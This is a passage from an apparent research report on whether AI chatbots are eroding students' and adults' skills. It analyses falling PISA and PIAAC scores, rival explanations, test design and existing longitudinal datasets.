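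Adults' scores have fallen too. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, known as PIAAC, tests people aged 16 to 65. In the decade or so before its latest round, in 2022 and 2023, literacy improved only in Finland and Denmark and declined in 11 countries, although numeracy improved in 8. American adults' average literacy score fell from 271 in 2017 to 258 in 2023, a drop of more than 0.2 SD. Few people had used a chatbot for long by then, so large falls in adult skills evidently happen without AI, though lower response rates in several countries may have changed who took the test.

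### Separating age, test year and birth year

PISA always tests fifteen-year-olds, so it can't show whether a fall in scores will last. A fall in reading scores in 2025 could be a cohort effect, in which those students still read less well in their thirties, or a period effect, in which something about 2025 lowered everyone's reading for a while. Results from one age group can't distinguish the two.

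Surveys that cover many ages, such as PIAAC, seem to solve this, but they meet a difficulty that no amount of data removes. Suppose a score depends steadily on age $A$, test year $T$ and birth year $B$:

$$Y = aA + pT + cB$$

Because $B = T - A$, the quantity $A - T + B$ is always zero. Researchers can therefore add any number $k$ to $a$ and to $c$, subtract it from $p$, and get exactly the same scores:

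$$(a+k)A + (p-k)T + (c+k)B = Y + k(A - T + B) = Y$$

Infinitely many combinations of ageing, period and cohort effects fit the data equally well, as the invented scores below illustrate.

| Mean unaided score (invented) | Test in 2025 | Test in 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Age 20 | 500 | 490 |
| Age 40 | 500 | 490 |

Suppose 20-year-olds and 40-year-olds have the same average score in 2025, and both averages are 10 points lower in 2045. One explanation is deskilling, in which scores fell by 10 points over those 20 years regardless of age or birth year, perhaps because people stopped practising. Another is never-skilling combined with ordinary ageing, in which people always lose 10 points between the ages of 20 and 40, and each generation starts adult life 10 points below the one born 20 years earlier. Both explanations fit all four averages exactly, but they call for different remedies, since adults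 would need practice in the first case and schools would need to change in the second.

Researchers need an outside assumption to choose between these explanations. They could assume that ageing affects this generation as it affected earlier ones, which other studies followed through adult life. But that assumption fails if AI changes how people age, for instance by taking over the work that used to keep a skill fresh, and this is the kind of effect the research is meant to detect.

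The difficulty applies only to steady trends. An abrupt drop in scores at every age in the same year would almost certainly be a period effect, because ageing and changes between generations are gradual. The pandemic was abrupt enough to cause such a drop. AI use has spread quickly, but any effect on skill will probably build up over years.

### How much of the fall came after chatbots

Reading scores were already falling before ChatGPT, so what matters is how much faster they fell afterwards. The simplest way to estimate this is to extend the earlier trend. Scores fell by 14 points between 2015 and 2022, or 2 a year, and at that pace would have fallen by another 6 by 2025. They fell by 14, about 8 points more than the earlier trend accounts for.

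| Subject | Fall 2015–22 | Expected fall 2022–25 at the same pace | Actual fall 2022–25 | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 14 | 6 | 14 | 8 |
| Mathematics | 13 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Science | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The result depends on which years define the trend. The OECD reports that reading scores fell by 25 points between 2018 and 2025. They fell by 11 points between 2018 and 2022, or 2.75 a year, and extending that slope to 2025 leaves about 6 of the 14 points lost after 2022 unexplained. But the 2018–22 period includes the school closures, and if those caused a one-off loss, there is no reason to expect the same loss again. Between 2015 and 2018, reading scores fell by only about 3 points, or 1 a year, and extending that slope leaves 11 of the 14 points unexplained. Mathematics scores hardly changed until 2018 and then dropped sharply. Extending the 2018–22 slope predicts a further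 fall of about 10 points by 2025, slightly more than the actual fall, while extending the earlier trend predicts almost no fall.

The choice of countries to average matters less here. The OECD doesn't list the countries behind the 28-point figure, but it also estimated a fall of 27 points over the decade from a trend line fitted to an average of 35 countries. Using that figure instead changes the leftover for reading by less than half a point.

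These leftovers don't measure the effect of AI, because they assume that every other influence carried on at its old pace, and several may have sped up. Chatbots had also been available to the students for less than three years, while reading had been declining since around 2012. The OECD's *Multidimensional student learning in PISA 2025* notes that a PISA score reflects everything students have learned up to the age of fifteen, so they learned most of what the 2025 test measured before they had chatbots.

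If the 8-point drop came entirely from the 29% of students who draft texts with chatbots at least weekly, those students would have lost about 28 points each on average. That is as large as the science gap between daily drafters and non-users, which already seemed too big for AI alone to explain. If AI instead affected all students, perhaps because teachers set less written work, the average loss would be only 8 points each. That is less extreme, but schools had also had little time to change.

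Differences between countries don't suggest that AI was the main cause of falling scores. *Insights and Interpretations* (Schleicher, 2026) names ten places where more than 40% of students draft with chatbots at least weekly. In the nine with comparable reading scores for 2022, the average rose by about 4 points, with gains in Türkiye, the Philippines, the United Arab Emirates, Thailand and Saudi Arabia. In Japan and Estonia, where students use AI for schoolwork less widely, reading fell by 13 and 12 points. The comparison is rough because many of the places with heavy use were improving from a low starting point, and their scores might have risen further without AI. But if chatbots did large and uniform harm, it should have shown up in those places first.

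### Rival causes of the fall in reading

#### The pandemic and time in class

The students who took PISA in 2025 were 10 or 11 when schools first closed. Scores did not fall more in countries that closed schools for longer, as they should have if closures had lowered scores directly. Between February and June 2020, Sweden kept its schools open, while Costa Rica and Colombia closed theirs for around 20 weeks. Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores fell by 21 points in Sweden and 9 in Colombia, and didn't change significantly in Costa Rica. Closures could still have lowered scores through remote teaching, lost friendships or changed attitudes to school, which aren't proportional to the number of weeks closed.

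More children now miss school regularly. Among fourth-graders in OECD countries, the share absent at least once every other week rose from 10.7% in 2019 to 14.8% in 2023. By itself, this would have little effect on average scores. If the extra 4% of children each missed a tenth of the year and learned nothing in that time, the average would fall by less than a tenth of a PISA point a year. Disorder in class affects more students. Teachers reported spending 16% of lesson time keeping order in 2024, up from 13% in 2018. If learning falls in proportion, average scores would drop by about 0.7 points a year, which could add up to a few points over several years.

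#### Problems that start in primary school

The best evidence against AI as the main cause of the falls in PISA scores probably comes from younger children. Schleicher reports that falls between 2016 and 2021 in PIRLS, an international reading test for nine- and ten-year-olds, foreshadowed most of the later falls in PISA. The PIRLS falls came too early for chatbots to have caused them.

PIRLS and PISA line up by birth cohort better in some years than in others. The children who took PIRLS in 2016 were about the right age to take PISA in 2022. Those who took PIRLS in 2021 were born about two years later than the PISA students of 2025, so no round of PIRLS tested the 2025 group at age ten. The 2021 round also took place during the pandemic, when some countries tested late. Still, if reading was already weaker at ten, much of the search for causes has to focus on early childhood.

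#### Phones and reading for pleasure

Smartphones spread at about the time reading scores began to decline, and the share of students who spend more than an hour a day browsing social networks has risen by almost six percentage points since 2022. Tatiana Íñiguez Berrozpe, a sociologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, objects that teenagers in Japan, South Korea and Estonia are highly connected and still score near the top. But that objection concerns the level of scores, not the trend, and reading scores in those three countries fell by 13, 15 and 12 points after 2022. Their schools may have started from a stronger position. The overlap in timing is still weak evidence that smartphones caused the decline, because so many other things changed in the early 2010s.

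Reading for pleasure has declined over a similar period. In NAEP's long-term survey, the share of American 13-year-olds who read for fun almost every day fell from 27% in 2012 to 14% in 2023. Across the OECD, more students in 2018 than in 2009 said they read only when they have to. Less reading could be both a cause and a result of weaker reading skills, since children who find reading hard enjoy it less.

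Spain doesn't fit the pattern. A national survey there found that 76.9% of people aged 14 to 24 read books in their spare time, six points more than in 2017, yet Spanish reading scores fell by 23 points between 2022 and 2025. Reading any book in one's spare time is a low threshold, and the survey relies on self-reports. The amount people read may also matter less than whether they read long and difficult texts.

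#### Migration, enrolment and curriculum

According to the OECD, changes in the mix of students don't explain the overall decline, and the reading gap between immigrant and non-immigrant students has stayed about the same. Bratsberg and Rogeberg found something similar in Norway by comparing siblings, whereas the OECD can only adjust for the characteristics it measured.

Changes in enrolment affect average scores more in poorer countries. Over the past decade, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Lebanon, Morocco and Paraguay raised the share of fifteen-year-olds eligible for PISA by 11 to 24 percentage points. The newly eligible students tend to have had less schooling, so the average can fall even if no student does worse. Cambodia's reading score rose despite this, which makes its improvement more impressive.

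New curricula could explain differences between countries but not a decline that so many share, because countries reform at different times and in different directions. In Spain, scores had begun to fall before schools applied the recent law that is often blamed for the decline. A common cause would have to be something like a general shift away from long texts, which is harder to date than a law.

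#### Why better-off students fell most

Any explanation also has to account for which students lost ground. Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores fell by 20 points among the most advantaged quarter of students and by only 4 among the least advantaged. The gap between the two groups therefore narrowed by 16 points, to 77. It was 88 in 2018, so it must have widened to about 93 by 2022, and all of the narrowing came in the period when chatbots arrived.

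Íñiguez argues that neither phones nor AI can explain this pattern. His claim seems too strong for AI, because the OECD found that frequent users tend to come from better-off families, and those students had more practice to lose if chatbots replace it. The pandemic may also explain the pattern. Disadvantaged students may have lost more during the closures and caught up somewhat since, which would make their later fall look small. José Saturnino Martínez, another sociologist, suggests that well-educated parents have less free time than they used to. These explanations predict different gaps within each country, and the published averages are not enough to distinguish between them.

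### Changes in the test and in how students take it

A score can fall because students read worse, they try less hard, or the test has changed. Effort is a serious concern in a test that doesn't count towards grades. In a 2019 experiment with mathematics questions from PISA, Uri Gneezy, John List and colleagues gave some students $25 just before the test and took back a dollar for each question they got wrong or left blank. The money raised American students' scores by an estimated 22 to 24 points on the PISA scale, but students in Shanghai did no better, presumably because they were already trying. Effort alone could produce a change nearly as large as the whole fall in reading scores since 2018.

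#### Hasty reading

There is some sign that students are putting less effort into PISA. In most countries, students said they tried less hard in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022. The OECD reports that "hasty" responses, which are both fast and wrong, nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9% of responses. In a separate part of the test, where students judge simple sentences quickly, the share of students classified as hasty readers rose from almost 7% to 11%.

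By a rough calculation, haste could account for about a third of the fall in PISA scores since 2018. If hasty responses rose from 5% to 9%, and students would have got 60% of the extra ones right by taking their time, they would lose 2.4 correct answers in every hundred. On questions of medium difficulty, students 100 PISA points apart differ by about 30 correct answers in a hundred, so the loss comes to about 8 points.

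The scoring may add to this. Over the same period, students left fewer questions unreached at the end of the test. Since 2015 the OECD has treated unreached questions as if the student had never received them, but it counts wrong guesses against the student. A student who clicks through the last five questions can therefore score lower than an equally able student who runs out of time.

Other measures show less evidence of declining effort. The OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* compares students who took the reading test in their first hour with those who took it in the second. Students tested in the second hour score more than 10 points lower, but that gap did not widen over time, and the decline since 2018 was often steeper among those tested in the first hour, so tiredness during the test explains little of the trend. Fewer students now tick the same answer all the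 way down a set of contradictory questions, such as whether they feel lonely at school and whether they make friends easily. That pattern should have become more common if more students had stopped caring about the test, so general indifference isn't obviously growing, even if students rush more over reading.

Whether haste counts as a loss of skill depends on what the test is for. An employer may not care whether a student has lost the ability to read a long article carefully or just no longer bothers to. Liu and colleagues suggested that AI might reduce people's patience for working alone, which would show up in PISA as rushing. Correcting the scores for effort could then remove part of the effect of AI. Tests with real rewards, like Gneezy's, would measure what students can do, and comparing the results with those of ordinary tests would show how much of that ability they choose to use.

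#### Screens and measurement invariance

Most countries moved PISA from paper to computers in 2015, about when reading scores began to fall. Students often do worse on a screen at first. Ben Backes and James Cowan (2019) studied Massachusetts schools that switched to an online state test and found that the switch lowered scores by about 0.10 SD in mathematics and 0.25 SD in English in the first year, and by less in the second. The OECD adjusted its 2015 results for the change, but comparisons between 2012 and 2015 are still less reliable than later ones. The falls since 2015 don't have this problem because nearly all countries used computers throughout, and in 2025 only six places, including Cambodia and Rwanda, still used paper.

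More subtle changes can affect a test even if its questions stay the same. Measurement invariance means that the same score stands for the same ability in different groups or years. For a single question $i$, it requires

$$P(\text{correct}_i \mid \theta,\, \text{year}) = P(\text{correct}_i \mid \theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the student's ability. In words, two students of equal reading ability should have the same chance of answering correctly whether they take the test in 2015 or 2025. A question about how to use a library catalogue would fail this condition, because today's students are less likely to have seen one. In 2004 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues checked five sets of IQ data from different generations and found that invariance did not hold. Some of the Flynn effect therefore reflected changes in what the tests measured, which fits Flynn's own doubts.

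Test designers look for questions that have become harder or easier than the rest. Between 2018 and 2022, PISA success rates fell most on questions that ask students to evaluate or combine information, and least on those that ask them to find a single fact. Over the longer period to 2025, the falls were more even across questions, though success rates still fell more on those with long texts. This could mean that one part of reading skill has weakened. It could also mean that students now have less patience for long texts on a screen, in which case the same question measures something slightly different than before. The OECD concluded that changes in measurement are unlikely to explain the decline, and a similar fall in NAEP, a separate test, supports that.

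AI could disturb measurement invariance in future. If schools respond to chatbots by replacing homework with supervised exams, students will get more practice at working under time pressure, and their scores could rise without any improvement in reading. If students mostly read short summaries written by chatbots, long texts could become unfamiliar as well as difficult. In either case, the average score would change, and researchers couldn't tell from the trend alone whether ability had changed.

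## Tests, usage records and existing datasets

A fall in average test scores could reflect a loss of skill, lower effort or a changed test. To tell these apart, researchers need to measure several outcomes, keep the tests comparable for decades, and record who used AI, when and for what. No existing survey does all three, though some come close enough to be worth extending.

### What to test

The most important outcome is how well people read, write and do arithmetic at fixed ages without AI, because a generation's loss of skill is defined in terms of unaided performance. Riva and colleagues list four things to assess in an individual: performance without assistance, retention, transfer to new problems, and the ability to detect errors. A study of a generation should also measure how fast people learn, how long they persist and how well they work with AI.

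#### Speed of learning

Someone who has forgotten long division but could relearn it in an afternoon has lost much less than someone who would need a school term. Researchers can measure learning speed by giving everyone the same short lesson without AI and testing them before and after. The lesson should cover something invented, such as a made-up number system, because people who already know part of a real topic would start ahead.

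For skills that people once had, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus devised a measure in the nineteenth century, known as savings:

$$S = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{relearn}}}{T_{\text{first}}}$$

Here $T_{\text{first}}$ is the time someone needed to learn the skill and $T_{\text{relearn}}$ is the time needed to recover it. An accountant who took 40 hours to learn a routine and 10 to relearn it after years of automation has savings of 0.75. A test on the first day back would show only that the accountant couldn't do the routine.

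PISA 2025 came close to testing this. According to the OECD, it included a new test of computational problem-solving, in which students used modelling and programming tools and ran experiments. But PISA changes its extra subject every round, and the OECD has chosen media and AI literacy for 2029, so there may be no other scores to compare with those from 2025.

#### Finding errors in AI output

People who can't spot an AI's mistakes can't safely supervise it. A test could show someone a set of AI-written solutions, some with planted errors, and ask which are wrong. Counting the errors found isn't enough, because a person who rejects everything finds them all. Psychologists use a measure called $d'$ ("d-prime") instead:

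$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of wrong answers the person flags, $F$ is the share of correct answers the person flags, and $z$ converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the correct ones has a $d'$ of about 1.7, while someone who flags 95% of the wrong answers and 60% of the correct ones has a $d'$ of about 1.4. The second person catches more wrong answers but is worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

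A test in which half the answers are wrong probably makes people look more alert than they are at work, where errors are rare. The test's errors also go out of date as models improve, so researchers would need one fixed set to follow the trend and another that they update.

The IEA, an international association that runs several of the large school surveys, also plans to include tasks on judging the accuracy of AI output in the 2028 round of ICILS, its computer literacy study of eighth-graders (IEA, 2025).

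#### Persistence

Liu's team suggested that AI makes people less willing to work through a problem alone, but based this on how often adults skipped a few questions. A better test would pay people for each correct answer on hard problems and record how long they try before giving up. Most people should be able to solve the problems with enough time, because giving up on an impossible problem is sensible.

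PISA asks students to rate their own perseverance. It asked several of the same questions in 2022 and 2025, and the OECD found that students in most education systems rated themselves lower in 2025. The OECD also warns that such answers depend on culture and on how people tend to fill in questionnaires. Lower ratings could mean that students give up sooner, or that they have become more modest or more honest when rating themselves.

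Records of behaviour during tests would be more reliable. The TIMSS & PIRLS International Study Center's *TIMSS 2023 Longitudinal Database*, from a mathematics and science survey, contains data on how students moved between screens. Researchers could use such data to see how students handled questions they found hard, including in past tests.

#### Performance with AI

Aided performance matters because gains in it could outweigh a loss of unaided skill. Riva and colleagues describe a trial by Autor and colleagues with 133 patent lawyers at 11 law firms. AI improved the juniors' drafting more than the seniors'. Three months later, on a different task without AI, the advantage from having used it was mainly among seniors, and juniors showed no average gain. Researchers who measured only aided work would have concluded that juniors benefited most, and they would have missed the improvement in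 juniors' daily drafting if they had measured only unaided work.

Researchers should also record how well the AI does alone. If a model scores 90 on some tasks and a worker using it also scores 90, the worker may be adding nothing. Riva and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which, on average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

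Aided scores will also rise as models improve, even if people don't change. To control for this, researchers could save a model whose weights are public and use it in every round. By 2036, though, a model from 2026 will seem clumsy, so researchers would also need to test people with a current model.

PISA 2029 may provide the first large international measure of this kind. Media and Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students’ Media and AI Literacy* reports that the test will simulate online environments, including generative AI tools. ACER, the Australian organisation that will run the round, expects more than 90 countries and economies to take part. A simulated chatbot in an exam still differs considerably from the chatbots students use on their phones.

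### Keeping tests comparable for decades

Supervision is now essential. On the ALEKS placement tests, scores on word problems rose at home and fell under supervision. Researchers also need to specify which tools "unaided" rules out. PISA, for instance, lets students use calculators, so it can't show whether they have lost mental arithmetic.

#### Secret questions

Test makers can't reuse a whole test for twenty years, but they can repeat some of its questions without publishing them. A common model of how people answer, the Rasch model, shows why this works:

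$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b_i)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the student's ability and $b_i$ is the difficulty of question $i$. Only the difference between them affects the result, so a fall in correct answers could mean weaker students or harder questions. If the same questions appear in both years, researchers can assume their difficulty hasn't changed and attribute the fall to the students.

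In the invented example below, the researchers analyse each year separately and set that year's average ability to zero.

| Secret question | Apparent difficulty, 2025 | Apparent difficulty, 2035 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.3 | +0.3 |
| D | 0.4 | 1.3 | +0.9 |

Questions A to C all look 0.3 units harder in 2035, so the students are probably 0.3 units weaker. Question D looks 0.9 units harder, perhaps because it mentions something that teenagers no longer come across. Test makers would investigate it and probably drop it. Keeping it would raise the estimated loss from 0.3 to 0.45 units.

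Real questions never shift by identical amounts, and the variation creates a linking error:

$$\text{linking error} \approx \frac{\sigma_{\text{shift}}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{shift}}$ is the spread of the shifts and $n$ is the number of repeated questions. With a spread of 0.25 and 25 questions, the error is 0.05. If students' abilities have a standard deviation of about one unit, a loss of 0.01 SD a year adds up to 0.10 over a decade, only twice the linking error. Repeating 100 questions would halve the error.

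Keeping test questions secret matters more than it used to, because a student who remembers a question can get a worked answer from a chatbot and share it the same evening. Survey organisations also publish some questions after each round, and they should now be much more careful about releasing those they wrote before November 2022. They can write new questions, but nobody can find out how hard these would have been for students who grew up without chatbots.

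#### Delayed retests

If the disruption from losing a tool fades at a steady rate, three equally spaced tests are enough in principle to separate it from lasting loss. Let $G_0$, $G_1$ and $G_2$ be the gaps between people who had the tool and people who didn't. The lasting loss is then

$$L = \frac{G_0 G_2 - G_1^2}{G_0 + G_2 - 2G_1}$$

For gaps of 0.20, 0.14 and 0.11 SD, the formula gives a lasting loss of 0.08 SD. But if chance raises the middle gap to 0.15 SD, it gives a gain of 0.05 SD. Few studies could measure a gap precisely enough to use the formula.

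Comparing the groups on a final test several weeks later is safer, because the disruption has probably gone by then. Each test should use different questions of equal difficulty to avoid practice gains. Researchers also need to know whether participants went back to AI in the meantime.

#### Skills that AI hardly touches

Researchers can also track abilities that people rarely hand to AI, such as repeating a string of digits, reacting quickly or catching a ball. If reading scores fall by 0.15 SD and digit memory falls by 0.05 SD, a general cause such as poor sleep or low effort may explain 0.05 SD of the fall in reading, leaving 0.10 SD for causes specific to reading.

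If AI makes people less patient with every kind of test, both scores fall, and subtracting one from the other hides part of the harm. Scores for different abilities, such as American adults' verbal and spatial scores, were already diverging before chatbots, so a gap that widens after 2022 is weak evidence of deskilling unless it widens faster than before. People may also start using AI for the comparison skill, as is already happening with reading graphs.

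### A growth chart for thinking

American paediatricians have compared children's height and weight with norms for their age since 1977. Brookings' *Is it time to measure cognitive stunting?* (2026) proposes doing something similar for thinking. It uses "cognitive stunting" for what happens when children hand over thinking tasks before they have developed the skills, which is close to never-skilling. Like slow growth, a low score would be a reason to look further but not a diagnosis.

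The article proposes that the US Congress study whether this is feasible, starting with which test could serve as the equivalent of height-for-age. One candidate is the NIH Toolbox, a set of short tests with norms for ages seven to over 85 and a companion set for ages three to six. The ABCD study of American adolescents or a new organisation might do the tracking.

The proposal's strengths are that it would test children repeatedly and without AI, and that it would start before secondary school, when habits may be easier to change. But it has several problems as a way of finding out whether AI harms children's thinking.

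If test publishers update their norms using children who grew up with AI, scores won't show a decline shared by everyone, because each child will be compared with the new, lower average. Obesity created the same problem for growth charts. When the US government revised its charts in 2000, it left out recent weight data for children aged six and over, so that heavier children wouldn't become the new normal. Tracking a decline in thinking skills would likewise need fixed norms, based on children tested before chatbots.

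Test scores are also much noisier than measurements of height. If a test has a reliability of 0.8, measurement error alone will make about one child in six appear to drop by 0.63 SD or more between two tests, which is over three years of schooling on the PISA scale. Parents and schools would worry about thousands of children whose skills had not declined.

Even error-free scores would show little about AI's effect on any one child. Normally, about 15.9% of children score more than 1 SD below the average. If AI lowered every child's score by 0.1 SD, the share below that same line would rise to 18.4%, so about six in seven of those children would have been there anyway. The average of a well-chosen sample would reveal the same loss without labelling anyone. Riva and colleagues similarly recommend that employers use tests of unaided competence to monitor the organisation, not to screen individuals.

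Existing tests may also miss the skills at risk. The NIH Toolbox mostly covers basic abilities such as attention, working memory, processing speed and vocabulary, and a child could do well on all of these without learning to build an argument. The article also raises the question of whether the Toolbox is sufficient.

Finally, the word "stunting" implies a cause and a direction. The article's evidence for harm includes a survey and a study of brain activity during essay writing, neither of which can show a lasting effect. The article acknowledges that AI can help children when teachers use it for a specific purpose, and that social media, sleep and exercise may also matter. A neutral name would suit the measure better, because it might equally find that children do better than their parents did.

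### Measuring exposure

A record of exposure should include the age at which someone started using AI, how much they use it, for which subjects, and whether they ask for answers or explanations. It should also cover people who don't use AI, since AI may have changed their schools. PISA already collects some of this. The OECD found that students spent around 1.4 hours a day on homework in 2025, 11% less than in 2022. About six in ten said they had been asked in lessons to judge the quality of information that AI produced.

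#### Questionnaires

Surveys are cheap, and they are the only method that covers every kind of AI at once. *Student engagement with AI tools in learning* (2025) reports a 2024 survey of how many Estonian pupils used AI and why. The survey covered 15,631 pupils in grades 6 to 12, a year before the country's national AI programme began.

People estimate their own AI use badly, and changes in question wording make estimates of trends even less reliable. According to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026), the Pew Research Center found that 54% of American teenagers had used a chatbot for schoolwork. Its 2024 figure was 26%, but that question covered only ChatGPT. Use has clearly risen, but we can't tell by how much from these two figures. A question about one recent task, such as the last essay a student handed in, would probably get more accurate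 answers than one about a typical week, and survey organisations could ask it in the same words for years.

#### Logs from devices and schools

Phones and laptops record which apps people open and for how long. The ABCD study has already logged smartphone use among a small group of participants. But these logs miss AI inside other software, such as the summaries above search results, and they can't distinguish between siblings who share a tablet.

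School licence records are less detailed but easier to get. Schools and districts have records of when they bought an AI tool, and researchers can match those dates to exam results without identifying students. These records resemble the Norwegian register of cable networks. However, AI use differs less between schools with and without a licence if most students already use a chatbot at home.

#### Providers' records

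Companies that run chatbots have the best data on how people use them, including the date of each conversation and what the user asked for. In 2025 Anthropic published an analysis of about 575,000 conversations from accounts with university email addresses. Anthropic used its own model to sort the conversations, and classed nearly half as requests for answers or finished content with little back-and-forth. The analysis had no test scores, so it could not measure what students learned.

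Whether a student asks for an answer or an explanation doesn't reliably show how they will use it. A student who asks for the answer to question 7 may be copying it or checking their own work, and one who asks for an explanation may paste it into an essay. It would help to record whether the student had already tried the problem, for instance by counting messages that include the student's own attempt. Teachers could sort a few hundred conversations by hand to check how often the software classifies them correctly.

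Linking conversations to exam results raises serious privacy problems because people tell chatbots about their health, families and relationships. Laws in the United States and the European Union restrict the collection of children's data, and many younger children use a parent's account, so the provider may not know that the user is a child.

Researchers can collect usage records through data donation. Several chatbots let users download their own history. With the student's and parents' consent, a program on the student's computer could sort the messages into categories and send researchers only the monthly counts. Students could still delete embarrassing conversations first, and those who agree to take part will differ from those who refuse. Researchers can at least check how different the two groups are by comparing their test scores.

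### The datasets that already exist

TIMSS tests mathematics and science in grades 4 and 8, and PIRLS tests reading in grade 4. NEPS, a German study, follows several groups of people and tests them repeatedly. NAPLAN, Australia's national school test, includes writing, and almost all pupils take it in years 3, 5, 7 and 9.

| Dataset | Ages | Frequency and next round | Data from before November 2022 | Same people followed | Taken without AI | AI use |
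|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISA | 15 | Every 4 years; 2029 | Since 2000 | Only in a few national add-ons | Yes, calculator allowed | Recorded in 2025 |
| TIMSS | About 10 and 14 | Every 4 years; 2027 | Since 1995 | Optional retest after a year | Yes, calculator in grade 8 | Planned for 2027 |
| PIRLS | About 10 | Every 5 years; 2026, results December 2027 | Since 2001 | No | Yes | Could be linked by school |
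| PIAAC | 16–65 | About every 10 years; early 2030s | Since 2011 | Only in a few national add-ons | Yes, calculator allowed | Could be linked by region |
| NAEP | Grades 4, 8 and 12 | Every 2 years for reading and mathematics in grades 4 and 8; 2028 | Since the 1970s | No | Yes, calculator in some sections | Could be linked by school or district |
| Nordic army tests | About 18, mostly men | Every year | Since the 1950s in some countries | Tested once, then followed in registers | Yes | Could be linked by school or person |
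| ABCD (United States) | 9–10 at the start | Yearly contact until about 2028 | Since 2016 | Yes | Yes | Could be added to questionnaires |
| NEPS (Germany) | Children to adults | Yearly surveys, tests every few years | Since about 2010 | Yes | Yes | Could be added to questionnaires |
| NAPLAN (Australia) | About 8–15 | Every March; 2027 | Since 2008, on an older scale | Yes, every two years at school | Yes, calculator in some sections | Could be linked by school |

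#### The international school surveys

PISA has the best record of AI use, but it tests different students each time. K-12 Dive reports that it moved from a three-year to a four-year cycle after 2025, so researchers will have fewer data points for tracking trends. The 2029 round will focus on reading for the first time since 2018 and will test students who were about nine when ChatGPT came out. The OECD's *Annex B1. Results for countries and economies* lists tables relating AI use to science and computational problem-solving, but none relating it to reading, where scores fell most, so researchers must calculate that comparison from the raw data.

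PIRLS is the most useful for studying never-skilling. IEA's *PIRLS 2026* describes a round that covers 63 education systems and runs from March to June in the northern hemisphere and from September to December in the southern. Most of the children tested were about six when ChatGPT appeared, so they have learned to read since then. But the round completes a move from paper to screens, which may affect scores in countries that used paper in 2021.

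TIMSS tests fourth- and eighth-graders every four years, so the fourth-graders of 2023 belong to the same birth cohort as the eighth-graders of 2027. Most countries tested the 2023 fourth-graders within months of ChatGPT's release. Researchers can see whether a country's position relative to others changed more over those four years than it did for earlier cohorts. They can't measure growth directly, because TIMSS reports the two grades on separate scales.

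Countries in IEA's *TIMSS 2027* can also choose to test the same students again a year later, as some did after the 2023 round. A country that did so both times could compare how much its students learned in 2023–24 and in 2027–28. No existing survey comes much closer to measuring a change in learning speed. AI was already in use in 2023–24, but chatbots were much less common then.

IEA's *TIMSS 2027 Frameworks* (2026) includes AI among the topics of the new questionnaires, though countries may not all ask about it in the same detail. The US National Center for Education Statistics submitted the 2023 forms as placeholders in *TIMSS 2027 Questionnaires* (2025). It expected the new forms to be very similar and promised final versions in January 2027. Testing in the northern hemisphere starts that March, according to IEA, so there is little time left to add a good question.

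#### Studies that follow the same people

The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study has cognitive scores for thousands of American children from the age of nine or ten. They were roughly 13 to 16 when ChatGPT came out, so researchers can use the scores to check whether the children's development changed course in adolescence. The study can't show what happens to children who have AI from the start, and its planned ten years are nearly over. Germany's National Educational Panel Study (NEPS) recruited a new group of fifth-graders in the 2022–23 school year, one of the last groups that researchers could first test when few children had used a chatbot for long.

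Few adults take the same test twice, but some countries have tested the same people again. Danish researchers gave the PIAAC test in 2011–12 to people who had taken PISA as fifteen-year-olds in 2000, and German researchers retested some of their PIAAC participants a few years later. Repeating the Danish study with people who took PISA in 2018 or 2022 would show how their skills changed between school and adult life, starting from scores recorded before chatbots were widely used.

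#### The closest combination

Norway probably has the best set of records for studying a whole generation. It tests pupils in reading and arithmetic every autumn in grades 5, 8 and 9, and the 2022 tests took place around the time ChatGPT was released. The ten-year-olds who took them will reach the age of army testing around 2030. National identity numbers let approved researchers link both sets of scores to siblings, parents, schools and later earnings. If municipalities supplied the dates of their AI licences and some pupils donated usage records, researchers would have the same people's scores from before and after exposure to AI.

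This combination still has gaps. The Norwegian army now uses an online questionnaire to decide whom to call in for tests, so the scores no longer cover a whole birth cohort. The army tests reasoning, arithmetic and vocabulary, but not writing.

PISA, TIMSS, PIRLS and PIAAC also don't test writing as a subject, though it is probably the school skill that people most often hand to chatbots. Australia tests writing every year through NAPLAN, but it reset the scale in 2023, so scores since then aren't directly comparable with those from 2008 to 2022. The first tests on the new scale took place in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release, and will have to serve as the baseline. None of the datasets has long-running measures of learning speed or of how well people find errors in AI output, and none combines logs of AI use with scores from before that use.

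#### Saving what is left of the baseline

Most adults over 25 finished school before chatbots arrived. Researchers could test a large sample of them now, without access to AI, and keep the questions secret so they can reuse them in later rounds. Some of these adults may already have lost skills by using AI at work, and more will have by 2030, so each year's delay makes the baseline less accurate.

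Old exam scripts could supply a baseline for writing skill. Examiners could read pairs of essays, one from 2019 and one from 2030, without knowing the dates, and choose the better one. With enough of these choices, researchers could place all the essays on a single scale. Cambridge Assessment did a related study with samples of English exam scripts from 1980 to 2014, counting features such as spelling and punctuation. Exam boards routinely destroy most scripts once the appeals period ends, so a study comparing essays this way depends on finding and keeping the few that survive from before 2022.

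## Study designs that could detect a lasting effect

To detect a lasting effect, researchers need people whose exposure to AI differs for reasons unrelated to their ability, and must test them without AI years later. Five designs nearly meet these requirements. The strongest is a lottery among schools, and the weakest is a forecast from short-run results. None can include a comparison group from a world where AI never spread, so each measures only part of the effect on a generation.

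### Rolling out AI in random order

An education ministry that plans to give schools an AI tutor, or to train teachers to use one, usually can't reach every school in the same year. It could draw lots for the order:

1. Before the draw, collect each school's earlier exam results and a list of its pupils with their identity numbers.
2. Draw lots to decide which schools start in 2027 and which in 2032.
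3. Count every pupil in the group of the school they attended on the day of the draw, even if they later move.
4. Compare the two groups' marks in supervised exams every year, then follow the pupils through official records into university and work.

*AI-Integrated Learning Management System for Middle School* (2026) proposes a study like this that would follow pupils through high school and beyond, but there are no results yet.

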